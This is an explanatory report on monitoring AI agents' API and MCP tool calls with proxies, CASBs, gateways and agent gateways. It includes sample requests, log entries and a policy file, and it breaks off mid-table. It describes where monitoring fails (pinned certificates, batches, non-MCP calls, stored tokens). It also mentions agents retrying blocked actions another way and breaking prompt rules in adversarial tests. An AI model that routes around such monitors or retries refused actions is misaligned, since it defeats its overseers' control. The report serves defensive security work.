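# Monitoring AI agents' API calls and tool use with enterprise security and access-control tools

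## How enterprise access tools work and how an agent acts

Enterprise access tools are security products that sit between a company's staff and the software they use over a network. They record who uses which application and block some data transfers and connections. Companies bought most of these tools for situations in which a person opens a SaaS application on a laptop or phone. SaaS applications are business software that the provider runs and customers use over the internet.

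AI agents now use the same applications. An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. It rarely needs the web page that a person would look at, because it can send requests to the application's API (application programming interface), which the provider maintains for other programs. It may send these requests from a computer the company does not own. How much of this the existing tools can monitor depends on where each product reads or stops traffic and on the route an agent's request takes.

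### Cloud access security brokers

A cloud access security broker (CASB) monitors and controls the use of cloud applications. The US standards institute NIST describes two generations in its *Guide to a Secure Enterprise Network Landscape* (2022). Early brokers listed the cloud services that staff used, including those the IT department had never approved (known as shadow IT). Later ones enforce policy by keeping sensitive data from leaving the organisation, flagging accounts whose behaviour suddenly changes, and looking for settings that expose data by mistake.

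A CASB can work from either of two positions. An inline CASB is a proxy, a server that receives the user's request, examines it and passes it on. Microsoft documents one such design in its product Defender for Cloud Apps. When an employee signs in to an application, the sign-in process redirects the browser to Microsoft's proxy, and the address changes from myapp.com to myapp.com.mcas.ms. The session then runs through the proxy, which can stop the download of a sensitive file to a personal laptop or the upload of a file that contains malware. (Microsoft's own Edge browser applies the controls itself, without the detour.)

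This design depends heavily on the browser. Session controls need an interactive sign-in, and Microsoft tells administrators to block installed apps because staff could use them to bypass the proxy. Microsoft's access controls do not work with installed apps that sign in non-interactively. A program that calls an API with a stored credential looks much more like one of those apps than like a person in a browser.

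An API-mode CASB connects to a company's account with an application and reads the data, settings and logs there through the provider's own API. Engineers call this kind of control out-of-band because it reads records of activity, usually afterwards, whereas an inline control sits in the path of a request and can block it. Cloudflare (2025), which sells both kinds, extended its API-mode broker to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in August 2025. For ChatGPT, the broker finds custom assistants that staff have shared with the public, API keys that nobody has replaced in a long time, and sensitive data in files attached to chats. The Gemini scan covers much less, because an API-mode broker can read only what the provider exposes and Google did not offer API endpoints for the rest.

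API scanning is also slow. Providers limit how many requests a broker may make, so Microsoft warns that some policies take several hours or even days to run. NSS Labs' *Cloud Access Security Brokers Part 2*, an older guide from a product-testing company, adds that API scans can raise an alert about an upload but cannot block it in real time, and that they reveal nothing about applications the company has not approved. Companies therefore tend to combine the modes. ASD's *Web services*, the Australian government's description of Defender for Cloud Apps, lists API connectors, a reverse proxy, and a component that collects logs to detect which cloud applications staff use.

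### Secure web gateways and TLS inspection

A secure web gateway is a proxy that inspects and filters traffic from company devices and networks to the web. It covers more than a broker does because it handles any site an employee visits. NIST describes it as fundamentally a web filter for outbound traffic from staff at headquarters, in branch offices and at home. *Modern Approaches to Network Access Security* (2024), written by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, with the FBI and agencies in Canada and New Zealand, also lists malware detection, user authentication and control over individual applications among the gateway's functions.

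Nearly all web traffic is encrypted with TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses. A gateway that doesn't decrypt this traffic can usually see little more than the site's name and the amount of data transferred. TLS inspection lets the gateway read the contents. CISA's *NSA Releases Cyber Advisory* (2019) defines it as a process of decrypting traffic, inspecting it and encrypting it again.

To let its gateway read encrypted traffic, the company first installs its own certificate authority, which issues the digital certificates that identify websites, on every device it manages. When an employee opens the company's sales database, the gateway responds in the database's place with a certificate signed by this authority, and the laptop accepts it. The gateway then decrypts the request, applies its rules and opens a second encrypted connection to the real database. It can read the full address,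 headers and body of everything that passes between the two connections.

So the traffic has to pass through the gateway, and the program that sends it has to trust the company's certificate. A browser on a managed laptop meets both conditions. A program that carries its own list of trusted certificate authorities may reject the certificate, and then the connection fails.

### Zero-trust network access

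Zero-trust network access (ZTNA) is mainly a replacement for the virtual private network (VPN). A VPN brings a remote employee into the company network through an encrypted tunnel, so an attacker who takes over one account can try to access every server reachable from there. By June 2024, CISA had counted more than 22 exploited vulnerabilities related to VPN compromise.

A zero trust network access (ZTNA) service admits a verified user or device to one application at a time. NIST describes three parts: a client or browser where the user starts, a controller that checks the request against policy, and a gateway that opens or blocks the connection. The controller can consider the user's identity, the device's state and location, and the time of day. Anyone it has not approved cannot tell that the application exists. The service repeats its checks during the session, and a user who wants a second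 application must repeat the full authentication process.

Zero trust network access (ZTNA) can allow or block an employee's connection to the payroll system based on who she is, which laptop she is using and the time of day. Once she is connected, the payroll system or a product that inspects the traffic must control which records she opens.

### One cloud service

Companies used to run such products as separate appliances in their own data centres, which worked well when employees were in offices. Then staff began working remotely and applications moved to the cloud. A remote employee's request to a cloud application had to go to the data centre for inspection and then back out to the internet, a detour NIST calls hair-pinning.

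Vendors responded by moving the inspection into the cloud as well. Cisco dates an early version to 2017, when several vendors and analysts defined a "secure internet gateway" that combined a web gateway, a CASB, a cloud firewall and protection for domain-name lookups. In 2019 the research firm Gartner coined the name secure access service edge (SASE) for a larger bundle that also includes the network links between a company's sites. Vendors sell the security half on its own as secure service edge (SSE). NIST notes that the services existed before and that SASE delivers them as a single package. SASE is still spreading, and CISA published guidance on it for US government agencies in June 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *New CISA Guide Helps Agencies Adopt SASE For Zero Trust* describes the older model, in which agencies sent all their internet traffic through a few central access points and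 remote users faced delays.

A small program on the employee's laptop sends traffic to the service's nearest site, which applies one set of policies. NIST lists two kinds of starting point for that traffic, people's devices and the company's own IT resources in data centres, branch offices or the cloud, but an agent's traffic can start elsewhere.

### How an agent acts

A language model on its own only produces output, mostly text. The program around it, called the harness, turns that output into actions and returns the results to the model.

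Suppose a customer's contract is up for renewal. The account manager asks an agent to read the customer's record in the CRM (customer relationship management system), fetch the contract from the company's document store, and email a summary to a colleague.

The harness sends her request to the model with a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its inputs. The model replies with a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. In this case, the call is to look up customer C-4471. The harness carries out the call, adds the record to the conversation and runs the model again. The record contains the contract's document number, so the model next calls the document store with that number. With the contract text in its input, the model writes the summary and calls the email tool. It then runs one last time to tell the account manager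 that the job is done. The task takes three tool calls and four runs of the model.

Nobody wrote that sequence in advance. Snowflake's *The Enterprise Guide to MCP Gateways* (2026), a post by the data company arguing for a new layer of control, contrasts agents with older integrations, where one system calls another along fixed routes with fixed credentials. An agent chooses its next call at run time, based on what the last one returned. If the CRM rejects a badly formed customer number, the harness normally passes the error to the model, which can correct the input and try again. A single mistake can therefore produce a series of slightly different requests.

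### A tool call in MCP

Every application has its own API, and a harness would need separate code for each. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for messages between agents and the servers that offer them tools. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind the standard, released the current revision on 28 July 2026. The harness contains an MCP client, the CRM sits behind an MCP server, and the first call of the example looks like this over HTTP:

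```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer (access token)
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: get_customer
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_customer",
    "arguments": { "customer_id": "C-4471" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
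        { "name": "sales-assistant", "version": "1.0" },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| `Authorization` | The credential that shows on whose behalf the client acts |
| `Mcp-Method`, `Mcp-Name` | Copies of the method and the tool's name, outside the body |
| `jsonrpc` | The version of JSON-RPC, a general format for asking another program to run a function |
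| `id` | A number that matches the reply to this request |
| `method` | The operation, here "run a tool" |
| `name` | The tool |
| `arguments` | The inputs that the model chose |
| `_meta` | The protocol version, the client's name as the client itself gives it, and the optional features it supports |

The server's reply repeats the `id` and carries the customer's record, or an error message with a flag that marks it as one.

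The two copied headers are meant for intermediaries. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, every message to a server over HTTP goes to one address, so a filter that works by address cannot distinguish a call that reads a record from a call that deletes one. A proxy can distinguish them by the tool's name in the header, without parsing the body. If the traffic is encrypted, the proxy must either decrypt the connection or be its destination to read the headers.

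The July revision also removed sessions, along with the session identifier that earlier versions sent with each request (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). Each message now makes sense by itself, which makes a single call easier to judge. But the protocol no longer supplies an identifier that links the CRM lookup to the email two calls later, so a monitor that tracks the sequence has to get that link from another source.

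Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call and that the client show the inputs before sending them. These are "should" clauses, so a harness can skip them and still conform to the specification. An agent can also act without MCP if its harness calls an application's API directly, runs a command-line program or operates a web browser.

### OAuth grants

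Each of the three calls contains an access token instead of the account manager's password. The token is a string of characters that the harness obtained through OAuth, the usual standard for letting one application use another on a person's behalf.

The first time she connects the agent to the CRM, the harness opens the CRM's sign-in page in her browser. She signs in, with a second factor if the company requires one, and the page lists the permissions the agent is requesting, perhaps to read accounts and contacts. Her approval is the OAuth grant. Once she gives it, the CRM's authorization server issues a short-lived code, which the harness exchanges for a token. The harness then attaches the token to each request, and the CRM allows only what both her own rights and the approved scopes permit. An earlier revision of the protocol, Model Context Protocol (2025), describes the purpose as letting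 the client make requests on behalf of the resource's owner. The document store and the mail service need separate grants.

Many services also issue a second token that the harness can use to renew the first, so the access a user grants may last for months, even while her laptop is shut. She proves her identity only once, and after that the service checks only that the caller holds the token. ZTNA repeatedly checks a person's session, but nothing automatically does the same for these calls.

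Agent access is sometimes managed less carefully than it is under OAuth. Snowflake describes developers who write permanent tokens into configuration files, agents whose access nobody reviews after setup, and integrations that run on a shared service account. It recommends having each user grant the agent access, partly because a shared account may expose records that the person asking has no right to see.

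### One task in four places

Suppose the harness is a desktop assistant on the account manager's laptop. The model still runs at the AI provider, so the task produces two streams of traffic from the laptop: four exchanges with the provider and three with the business applications. The exchanges with the provider also carry company data, because the harness has to send the customer's record and the contract back to the model. If the MCP server is a small program on the laptop, the harness can pass it the message through the machine's own input and output channels, without using the network. For that step, only the server's ordinary API request to the CRM leaves the laptop. Snowflake notes that such a local server works as soon as a developer starts it, and that security teams have no inventory of these servers.

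The company might instead run the harness on a server in its own cloud account. A timer or an event can start the task there without an employee, say sixty days before the contract ends. The three tool calls go to the same applications but leave from the company's cloud network. The program that directs employees' traffic into a SASE service runs on their laptops, not on this server, so the company has to route the server's outbound traffic through a proxy itself. If the company also runs its own MCP servers, some calls travel only between its own machines. Security teams had trouble seeing this kind of traffic even before agents arrived. NIST wrote in 2022 that over 75% of network traffic stayed within the local network or ran between servers, where it was largely invisible to them.

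Many employees use agents that run on the AI provider's servers. The account manager types her request into an assistant in her browser, which she connected to the CRM, the document store and her mailbox through OAuth some weeks earlier. Her laptop only exchanges messages with the assistant. The provider's servers call the three applications over cloud-to-cloud connections that bypass the company's network inspection, so the contract may never pass through a machine the company controls.

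Agents that use a browser can also run in the cloud. Muse, Meta's personal agent, operates a browser inside a cloud virtual machine. Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026) reports that in a sample of Muse traffic measured by DataDome, a bot-detection company, 99.3% of requests came from cloud and content-delivery infrastructure. These requests reach the website from a data centre, not from the user's location.

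Finally, the agent may be a feature of the CRM. The vendor's harness then reads the customer's record inside the vendor's own systems, possibly without any API call that an outsider could intercept. Only the contract lookup and the email have to leave those systems, and the vendor's servers send them under grants that an employee or administrator gave the CRM. Salesforce reports that the average agent on its platform could act on two skills at the beginning of 2025 and six by the end of the year. In one of its examples, a jewellery retailer's agent connected to order systems and product catalogues handles 60% of routine support requests at peak times.

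### Agent traffic, and where to watch it

Some software companies now publish figures on how much agents use their products. Model Context Protocol quotes a statement from Honeycomb, released with the July 2026 version of MCP, that agents make nearly 20% of all its monthly interactive queries. Honeycomb's product lets engineers query data about running software. According to Snowflake, the workplace software company Atlassian told investors in August 2026 that MCP calls had risen 400% in one quarter, with hardly any change in people's use of its web and mobile applications. Honeycomb's figure is easier to interpret because Atlassian's growth rate, without a starting figure, doesn't show the volume of calls.

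Counts of AI agent traffic to public websites are far higher, but they include crawlers that collect pages. DataDome recorded nearly 25 billion requests from AI agents in the third quarter of 2026, up 41.5% from the previous quarter, and Help Net Security reports that two Meta crawlers made almost half of them. These counts therefore don't measure how often agents open customer records.

There are five competing proposals for where a company should monitor AI agents. The first is to inspect their traffic on the network by extending the gateways and brokers the company already owns. The second is to send tool calls through an agent gateway, a proxy that checks, forwards and records each call. The third is to give every agent its own account, so that the company can limit and trace what it does and revoke its access. The fourth is to rely on the SaaS applications' own records, which cover an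 agent's activity in those applications wherever the agent runs. The fifth is to put the monitor in the harness or on the machine that runs it, close to the model's output and the resulting commands.

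## The case for inspecting agent traffic on the network

A company that runs a secure web gateway already has much of what it needs to monitor an agent on an employee's laptop. The laptop trusts the gateway's certificate and sends its traffic through the gateway, which logs which employee it came from. Vendors of gateways and inline CASBs want to extend this inspection to agents. Netskope (2025), which sells both, says more than 30% of the Fortune 100 are its customers. Zscaler, a competitor, says its platform handles 750 billion transactions a day. Many large companies could therefore start monitoring agents without installing a new system.

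The proxy also works with any harness. Gerstenhaber and Johnson, in *How Cloudflare detects MCP traffic and helps secure it*, note that an employee can connect Claude Code, Cursor or VS Code to a new MCP server, approved or not, with one line of configuration. A company that put its controls inside the harness would have to rebuild them for each program. A gateway reads requests after they leave the program, so the company needs only one set of controls. Microsoft makes the same argument for the MCP firewall in its cloud gateway. The firewall requires no change to the protocol, the client or the server, according to the Microsoft documentation reproduced in Entra Diff's *Configure Global Secure Access MCP firewall to secure Model Context Protocol traffic* (2026).

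Network inspection also lets a company apply a single policy to staff and agents. A rule against sending customer lists to unapproved sites depends on the content and the destination, so it can stop an upload whether the account manager or an agent sends the file. Zscaler's *MCP, A2A, and WebSockets* recommends that companies give code editors, command-line tools and agent platforms the same rules as the chat assistants their staff use. Unlike an API-mode CASB, the proxy can also block a request before the CRM receives it.

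The vendors' case applies only to traffic that passes through the proxy, so it leaves out agents that run on an AI provider's servers. It is strongest for a desktop assistant on a managed laptop.

### What the proxy can read

Suppose the account manager's assistant runs on such a laptop and looks up customer C-4471. The gateway can handle that lookup as encrypted traffic, as a decrypted web request or as a parsed MCP message, and each gives the security team more information than the one before.

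If the gateway leaves the traffic encrypted, it has only a record of the connection. Microsoft defines a connection in its traffic logs by the addresses and ports at both ends and the full domain name. If the record also includes times and data volumes, an analyst could see the laptop exchange data with the AI provider, then the CRM, then the provider again, and might guess that an agent was at work. But the analyst could not tell whether the agent had read the customer's record or deleted it. The contract would appear only as a larger transfer from the document store. A rule based on connection records can allow or block a whole destination, which helps against an AI service the company has never approved but is little use for the CRM, which the sales team needs.

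Decryption turns the lookup into a readable web request. If the harness calls the CRM's own API directly, the request might begin like this:

```
GET /api/customers/C-4471 HTTP/1.1
Host: crm.example.com
Authorization: Bearer (access token)
```

A web API typically uses the HTTP method GET to read a record and DELETE to remove it. The method and the address together describe the action fairly well. Cloudflare's *HTTP policies* lists both as criteria a gateway rule can match, along with the user's identity and the state of the device. An administrator could let the sales team read customer records from managed laptops and block every DELETE request to the same application.

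That rule would do nothing if the assistant used MCP, which sends both lookups and deletions as POST requests. If the client is too old to send the header with the tool's name, the gateway has to look inside the message. Cloudflare's *Detect MCP traffic in Gateway logs* shows how to do this with a general data-loss scanner, which searches outgoing data for patterns such as card numbers. The administrator gives it patterns for MCP operations, including `tools/call`. The scanner reads only the first 1,024 bytes of the body. The CRM lookup fits easily within that limit, but JSON fields can come in any order, so the scanner would miss the method's name if a harness put a long email before it.

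A gateway that parses MCP avoids this problem because it reads the message as a set of named fields. Older network monitors are a poor substitute. Sohail (2026) found in *When Agents Look Like Beacons* that standard intrusion-detection rules and traffic scoring raised almost no alerts on MCP traffic in a small testbed, even after decryption.

Microsoft documents the fields that its gateway logs for each MCP message. The CRM lookup would produce two entries with the same event ID, one for the request and one for the response:

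| Field | Entry for the CRM lookup |
|---|---|
| Sub-activity | `tools/call` |
| Event type | Request, then Response |
| Content | `get_customer` with the argument C-4471, then the customer's record |
| Destination URL | The address of the CRM's MCP server |
| MCP client name | `sales-assistant` |
| User principal name | The account manager's sign-in name |

An investigator could reconstruct the step from these two entries. The content field holds up to 65 KB per event, enough for a customer record but possibly not for a long contract. Microsoft advises administrators to rely on the destination URL rather than the client name, because the harness supplies that name itself. The user field contains the account manager's name, although the model chose the call.

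Parsing also allows much finer rules. In one worked example that Entra Diff reproduces, an administrator blocks a single tool and the server's other tools keep working. The sales team's agents could be allowed to call `get_customer` but not `delete_customer`. The gateway has to block a deletion at the request, because the record is gone by the time a response comes back. It can still block a lookup at the response, before the record reaches the laptop and then the AI provider.

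### What the vendors sell

Netskope was early with a full set of these controls. In December 2025 it announced that its platform could identify the MCP servers and clients in use at a company, with details such as each one's name, address, version and data source. It also gave MCP servers the kind of risk score it already gave cloud applications. Administrators could block MCP traffic by default and allow approved exceptions, and the platform would log sessions, tool requests and responses. It would also look for passwords and intellectual property in the data passing through tools. IT Brief New Zealand's *Netskope adds MCP controls to secure enterprise AI use* (2025) reported that data-loss rules could then block or quarantine what it found. The features were then in preview, and Netskope expected general release in the first half of 2026.

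Netskope now has product documentation for the access rules. Its competitors' descriptions vary widely in quality. Zscaler's *What's New in GovCloud* (2026) is a set of release notes for government customers, and Palo Alto Networks' *Securing the Agentic Shift* (2026) is a blog post promoting the company's products. The table separates documented features from those a vendor has only announced or advertised.

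| Vendor | Feature for MCP traffic | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Netskope | Allow, alert on or block traffic by server, activity, risk score or protocol version | Documentation |
| Netskope | Discover servers and clients, log tool requests and responses | Announcement |
| Microsoft | Allow or block a server, a tool, a method or a protocol version | Documentation (preview) |
| Cloudflare | Search logs for typical MCP addresses, scan request bodies for MCP methods | Documentation |
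| Cloudflare | Flag, allow or block any decrypted request with MCP's version header | Company blog (experimental) |
| Cloudflare | Control the use of specific tools | Promised for later |
| Zscaler | Record MCP transactions in the web log | Release notes |
| Zscaler | Enforce access rules on each agent interaction (AI Broker) | Launch post |
| Palo Alto Networks | "Visibility and control over MCP connections" (Prisma Access) | Company blog |

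The documented features come with conditions that the announcements omit. Customers who already own Netskope's proxy must buy a separate licence, Agentic Broker, to use its MCP rules, and an add-on to that licence to use data-loss rules. To block a server missing from Netskope's catalogue, an administrator must create a profile for it, and each profile takes only one address. Netskope also offers rules based on the `mcp-session-id` header, but since the July revision of MCP, these match only older clients.

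Microsoft acknowledges that its firewall inspects MCP only over HTTP and cannot monitor servers that run on the laptop itself. The firewall also skips JSON-RPC batches, which bundle several calls into one message, so a call to a blocked tool could get through if the server accepts batches.

Cloudflare's detector checks only whether each decrypted request carries the header with MCP's protocol version. Before August 2026, Cloudflare searched its logs for hostnames containing "mcp" and for paths such as `/mcp`. That search missed any server with an ordinary address and sometimes matched unrelated sites. The header is better evidence, but Gerstenhaber and Johnson warn that its absence doesn't rule out MCP traffic. A client on an older version of the protocol sends its opening request without the header, and versions before June 2025 did not define it. The detector should miss fewer requests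 as companies update their clients, because the July revision requires the header on every POST request.

For now, Cloudflare recommends using the detector to find unapproved servers and block direct connections to them. Approved servers go behind its MCP portal, an agent gateway with finer controls. In March, Cloudflare added an option to also send the portal's traffic through the web gateway, so that the existing data-loss rules apply to it (Cloudflare, 2026).

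Zscaler's AI Broker and Palo Alto Networks' Prisma Access are harder to assess. Zscaler launched AI Broker in June 2026 as an inline control with a registry of what each agent may access. It called the product "first to market", although Netskope had previewed MCP access rules six months earlier. Zscaler does not explain in its launch post which parts of a message a rule can match, and Palo Alto Networks describes Prisma Access in a single sentence. Either product may do everything that Microsoft's does, but a buyer would need the technical documentation or a trial to find out.

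### When the certificate fails

Network inspection requires no change to the agent only if the harness already accepts the company's certificate. If the harness uses its own list of trusted authorities, an administrator can often add the company's authority to it, but this is a small change to the agent that someone has to make on every machine. If the harness accepts only its provider's own certificate, which is called pinning, the administrator can't do this.

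The company must then either block that program or exempt its destination from decryption. Netskope states that its MCP rules do not evaluate exempt traffic, and Cloudflare's detector has the same limit. If the CRM's hostname is exempt, the gateway can only record connections to it and cannot distinguish a lookup from a deletion. The exemption also covers every other program that connects to the CRM, including those that would have accepted the certificate.

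Vendors have two answers to this. Zscaler publishes instructions that an AI assistant can use to audit a customer's decryption rules for bypasses. This helps a security team find forgotten exemptions, but it cannot make a program accept a certificate. Microsoft goes further by letting its agent-building platform, Copilot Studio, send agent traffic straight to Microsoft's gateway, which logs the MCP messages without TLS inspection. Microsoft can do this because it controls both products. Another company's harness would need the same kind of integration, even though the vendors argued that agents would not need any.

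### Browser agents in a user's session

An agent can also work in the account manager's browser, where she is already signed in to the CRM. It opens the customer's page, reads it and clicks through to the contract. The browser accepts the company's certificate, so the proxy can decrypt the traffic. But the proxy receives page loads, background requests from the page's scripts, and submitted forms instead of tool calls. These all come from her laptop with her session cookie, and her own clicks would produce the same requests.

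Timing might reveal the agent, though an agent that waits for its model between clicks can be about as slow as a person. Traffic to the AI provider may be better evidence, because the harness has to send the page to the model. A proxy that decrypts this traffic could find the customer's record in it as text. If the harness sends screenshots instead, text patterns won't match unless the product also reads images.

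So the proxy can still enforce rules that apply to everyone, such as a ban on uploading contracts to personal storage, but it cannot reliably enforce a rule that lets the account manager delete a record while forbidding her agent to. Coding agents' actions can also be mistaken for their users' actions. Palo Alto Networks' *Securing the AI Enterprise* describes an agent that downloads a software library, writes code and runs it. In this example, the company's logs attribute all three actions to a developer who may have approved the agent weeks before.

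Zscaler has responded by putting controls inside its own browser. The browser can check calls made through WebMCP, a proposed web standard on trial in Chrome that lets a site offer functions, such as "update the cart", for an agent to call. These calls are much easier to interpret than clicks, but the method depends on websites adopting the standard, and an agent that clicks the buttons instead makes no WebMCP calls. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Zscaler also launched a product in June that covers browsers, extensions and local AI tools on employees' devices. Both products put the control on the device, so they only weakly support the idea that the network is the right place to watch browser agents.

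### API calls outside MCP

Much of the new inspection applies only to MCP. A harness that calls the CRM's ordinary API sends no MCP header and no `tools/call`, so neither Cloudflare's detector nor Microsoft's MCP firewall will act on the request. Even if a company blocks all MCP traffic, an agent that can run commands on the laptop can still call the CRM's API if it has a token that the API accepts.

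The older gateway rules still apply to agents' API calls and may be enough. A rule that blocks DELETE requests works as well on an agent's calls as on any other program's. It works less well when an API, like MCP, uses one address for every operation and describes the action in the request body. The proxy then needs a parser for that application's format, and a company may use hundreds of applications.

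Existing rules can also fail on an agent's traffic because of ordinary bugs. In August, Trend Micro (2026), which sells a similar gateway, fixed a fault that had kept its data-loss rules from properly blocking file uploads by Claude Code's command-line program, even though the customer's policy covered those uploads. Anyone relying on one policy for people and agents should test it with each harness in use, since the vendor may have built and tested the rule for browsers.

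Long-lived connections are also hard to inspect. Some AI services use WebSockets, a protocol that keeps a two-way connection open and sends data in small pieces. Zscaler explains in a post that data-loss scanners are designed for complete files or messages, and that much of the exchange is over by the time a scanner has gathered enough pieces to judge. It proposes inspecting the whole session, across several prompts and responses. The post gives less detail about this remedy than about the problem, and doesn't say how long the product holds data back. The delay matters because a scanner has to hold back the pieces until it has the full message if it is to stop a leak rather than only report it, and this slows the agent down.

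### The privacy cost

Companies have decrypted their employees' web traffic for years, usually with exceptions for banking and health sites. The practice is more intrusive with agents because their messages contain so much information. Gerstenhaber and Johnson call the arguments the most sensitive part of a tool call, since they can include source code, customer data or a search query. The tool's responses may contain whole records.

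In the renewal task, Microsoft's log could capture the customer's record from the CRM's response and then the contract from the document store's response. Microsoft's prompt logging covers eleven AI applications, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. If the account manager uses one of them, her full prompts go into the same log under her name, including any questions about her health or her manager. Microsoft also lets her company forward the entries to a central security log for long-term storage. Her company then has a second copy of its customer data, which the CRM's access rules do not protect.

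The vendors respond by restricting who can read the log. Zscaler's March 2026 release lets a company obscure AI prompts from some administrators, and Microsoft requires a security role to open the MCP records. These limits are sensible, but the products still decrypt and store the messages.

A company could log less of each request. A gateway could decrypt the request, read the tool's name from the header, record that the account manager's assistant called `get_customer` at 10:14, and discard the rest. But if customer data later leaked, the company could not tell from the log whose record the agent had fetched.

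## The case for a gateway between agents and their tools

An agent connects directly to an agent gateway, so the gateway doesn't have to intercept traffic addressed to another server, as a secure web gateway does. The company replaces the address of the CRM's MCP server in the harness's settings with the gateway's address, and the gateway forwards permitted calls to the CRM. The encrypted connection ends at the gateway, so the gateway can read each call without a company certificate on the agent's machine.

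The agent can therefore run almost anywhere. An assistant on the AI provider's servers bypasses the company's network, but those servers can send a request to a gateway as easily as to the CRM. Okta's *The AI security blind spot in your enterprise* lists Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Salesforce Agentforce among the agents its gateway supports, along with any other agent that can use an MCP address. (Okta's main business is the service that signs a company's staff in to their applications.)

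The gateway receives each action as the tool name and arguments the model chose. Calls to the CRM, the document store and the mail service all have this structure, so the gateway doesn't need a separate parser for each application. It can also refuse a call before it reaches the application.

The best argument for a gateway is that it can keep credentials for the company's tools away from the agent. In the usual OAuth arrangement, the harness holds a token for the CRM, and an agent that can run commands could use that token to call the CRM's API directly. If the gateway holds the CRM's token and the agent has only a token for the gateway, a direct call fails, and nobody can steal the CRM's token from the agent. But the company also has to close other routes, because the agent can skip the gateway if the account manager can still approve a direct OAuth grant or a developer has left an old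 API key in a configuration file. The company therefore has to measure how many actions pass through the gateway.

A gateway applies the same rule whatever the model does, whereas an agent may break rules written into its prompt. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* reports an internal test of such prompt rules using 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial. The agent broke policy in 26.67% of cases, which Microsoft describes as more than one in four adversarial scenarios. The exact rate means little now because the test was small, Microsoft itself offers the remedy, and models have changed since April 2026. Posta (2026), in *MCP Guardrails with AARM and Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, also prefers to enforce checks outside the agent's own program, because the program is an untrusted place for them.

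### One call, step by step

Suppose the account manager's assistant needs the record of customer C-4471. The most detailed public description of what happens next comes from an open-source project called agentgateway, a name that is easy to confuse with the general term "agent gateway".

The harness first presents a token, typically a signed list of claims about the caller, such as a user name and a role. According to agentgateway's *About MCP guardrails*, the gateway validates the token before doing anything else, and every later rule can refer to those claims. The token may identify the account manager, or the agent itself if the company's identity provider has issued the agent an identity.

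The harness then requests the list of available tools. The gateway fetches the CRM's list, removes the tools this caller may not use and returns the rest. A shorter list also saves money, because the harness sends the tool descriptions to the model on every turn. However, *7 practical MCP policies with agentgateway* (Jausovec, 2026) points out that a client can still send a handwritten call to a hidden tool, so the gateway checks permission again when the call arrives.

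agentgateway's *MCP authorization* explains that tool rules can match a tool's name and server but not its arguments. A company that wants to check arguments has to add a guardrail or a policy on the route. This matters whenever one tool can do both harmless and serious things. In one of Jausovec's examples, a rule based on names cannot distinguish a deployment to a test system from one to the live system.

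Some calls need a person's approval. The Python version of Microsoft's gateway lets administrators mark tools as sensitive and supply a function that returns "approved", "denied" or "pending". If there is no such function, the gateway blocks the call as pending. The sample function in Microsoft's tutorial *MCP Security Gateway* approves or denies calls by the tool's name, without asking anyone, yet the gateway records "Approved by human reviewer" as the reason for approval. An auditor would need to know what the function does before relying on that entry.

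The gateway now attaches the CRM's credential and forwards the call. In agentgateway, an administrator can assign a credential to one server, so the document store never receives the CRM's token. Jausovec recommends a single shared address only when the company owns these credentials. If each user has to approve access in a browser, he suggests a separate address for each server. When the company owns the credential, the CRM can't by itself identify the employee behind a call, so the gateway's rules have to keep the agent away from records that employee isn't allowed to see. The gateway also becomes a valuable target, since an intruder who got into it could use the credentials for several systems.

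The CRM's reply passes back through the gateway. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification, requires the gateway to scan replies for instructions aimed at the model, leaked credentials, personal data and web addresses that could be used to send data out. The gateway can block the reply, remove the offending parts or only log the problem. It blocks by default, and the draft counts email addresses as personal data, so it would probably block most customer records and a sales team would have to loosen the rule from the start.

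Finally, the gateway records each call, including those it refuses. When an agentgateway guardrail rejects a tool call, the harness receives a tool result marked as an error. The model may then try to do the same thing another way, so a refusal followed by a slightly different call is worth investigating.

### A policy for customer records

Microsoft's *MCP Governance Policies* documents a compact format for these rules. The proxy goes through them in order and applies the first one that matches. A policy for the sales team's agents, in front of the CRM's MCP server, might be:

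```yaml
version: "1.0"
mode: enforce

rules:
  - tool: "get_customer"
    action: allow
    rate_limit:
      requests: 30
      per: minute

  - tool: "update_customer"
    action: allow
    conditions:
      - argument_not_matches:
          field: "^(credit_limit|account_owner)$"

  - tool: "*"
    action: deny
    reason: "Not permitted for the sales assistant"
```

The agent may look up at most thirty customers a minute and may correct a phone number. It may not change a credit limit or give the account to another salesperson. The last rule denies everything else, including `delete_customer`.

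Suppose the agent looks up C-4471 and then tries to raise that customer's credit limit. In the format that Microsoft documents for its Python gateway, the two entries would look like this, apart from the time:

| Field | Allowed call | Refused call |
|---|---|---|
| `agent_id` | `sales-assistant` | `sales-assistant` |
| `tool_name` | `get_customer` | `update_customer` |
| `parameters` | `customer_id`: C-4471 | `customer_id`: C-4471, `field`: credit_limit, `value`: 50000 |
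| `allowed` | true | false |
| `reason` | Allowed by policy | Not permitted for the sales assistant |
| `approval_status` | null | null |

A rule based only on tool names would have allowed both calls, because the agent needs `update_customer` for phone numbers.

The policy's rule for updates lists the forbidden fields, so if the CRM's vendor later adds a field for payment terms, the agent can change it. Jausovec warns of the same problem with lists of forbidden tools, which let the agent use any tool the server adds later. It would be safer to list the few fields the agent may edit.

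The entries also don't show whether the CRM returned the record. Microsoft promises in its launch post for the toolkit that logs will include the outcome of each call, but its *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* states that the audit trail records attempts and decisions and does not verify results. The second description is more specific, so buyers should base their plans on it.

### Four gateways

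The four products in the table differ most in which calls they can block and who holds the credentials. The table's entries come from the product makers' documentation and announcements.

| Gateway | What rules can depend on | Application credentials | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okta Agent Gateway | The agent, the user and the tool | Okta holds them and issues short-lived tokens | General release since 8 October 2026 |
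| agentgateway | The caller's claims, the server and the tool, with separate rules for arguments and replies | The gateway attaches them, server by server | Open source, version 1.6 |
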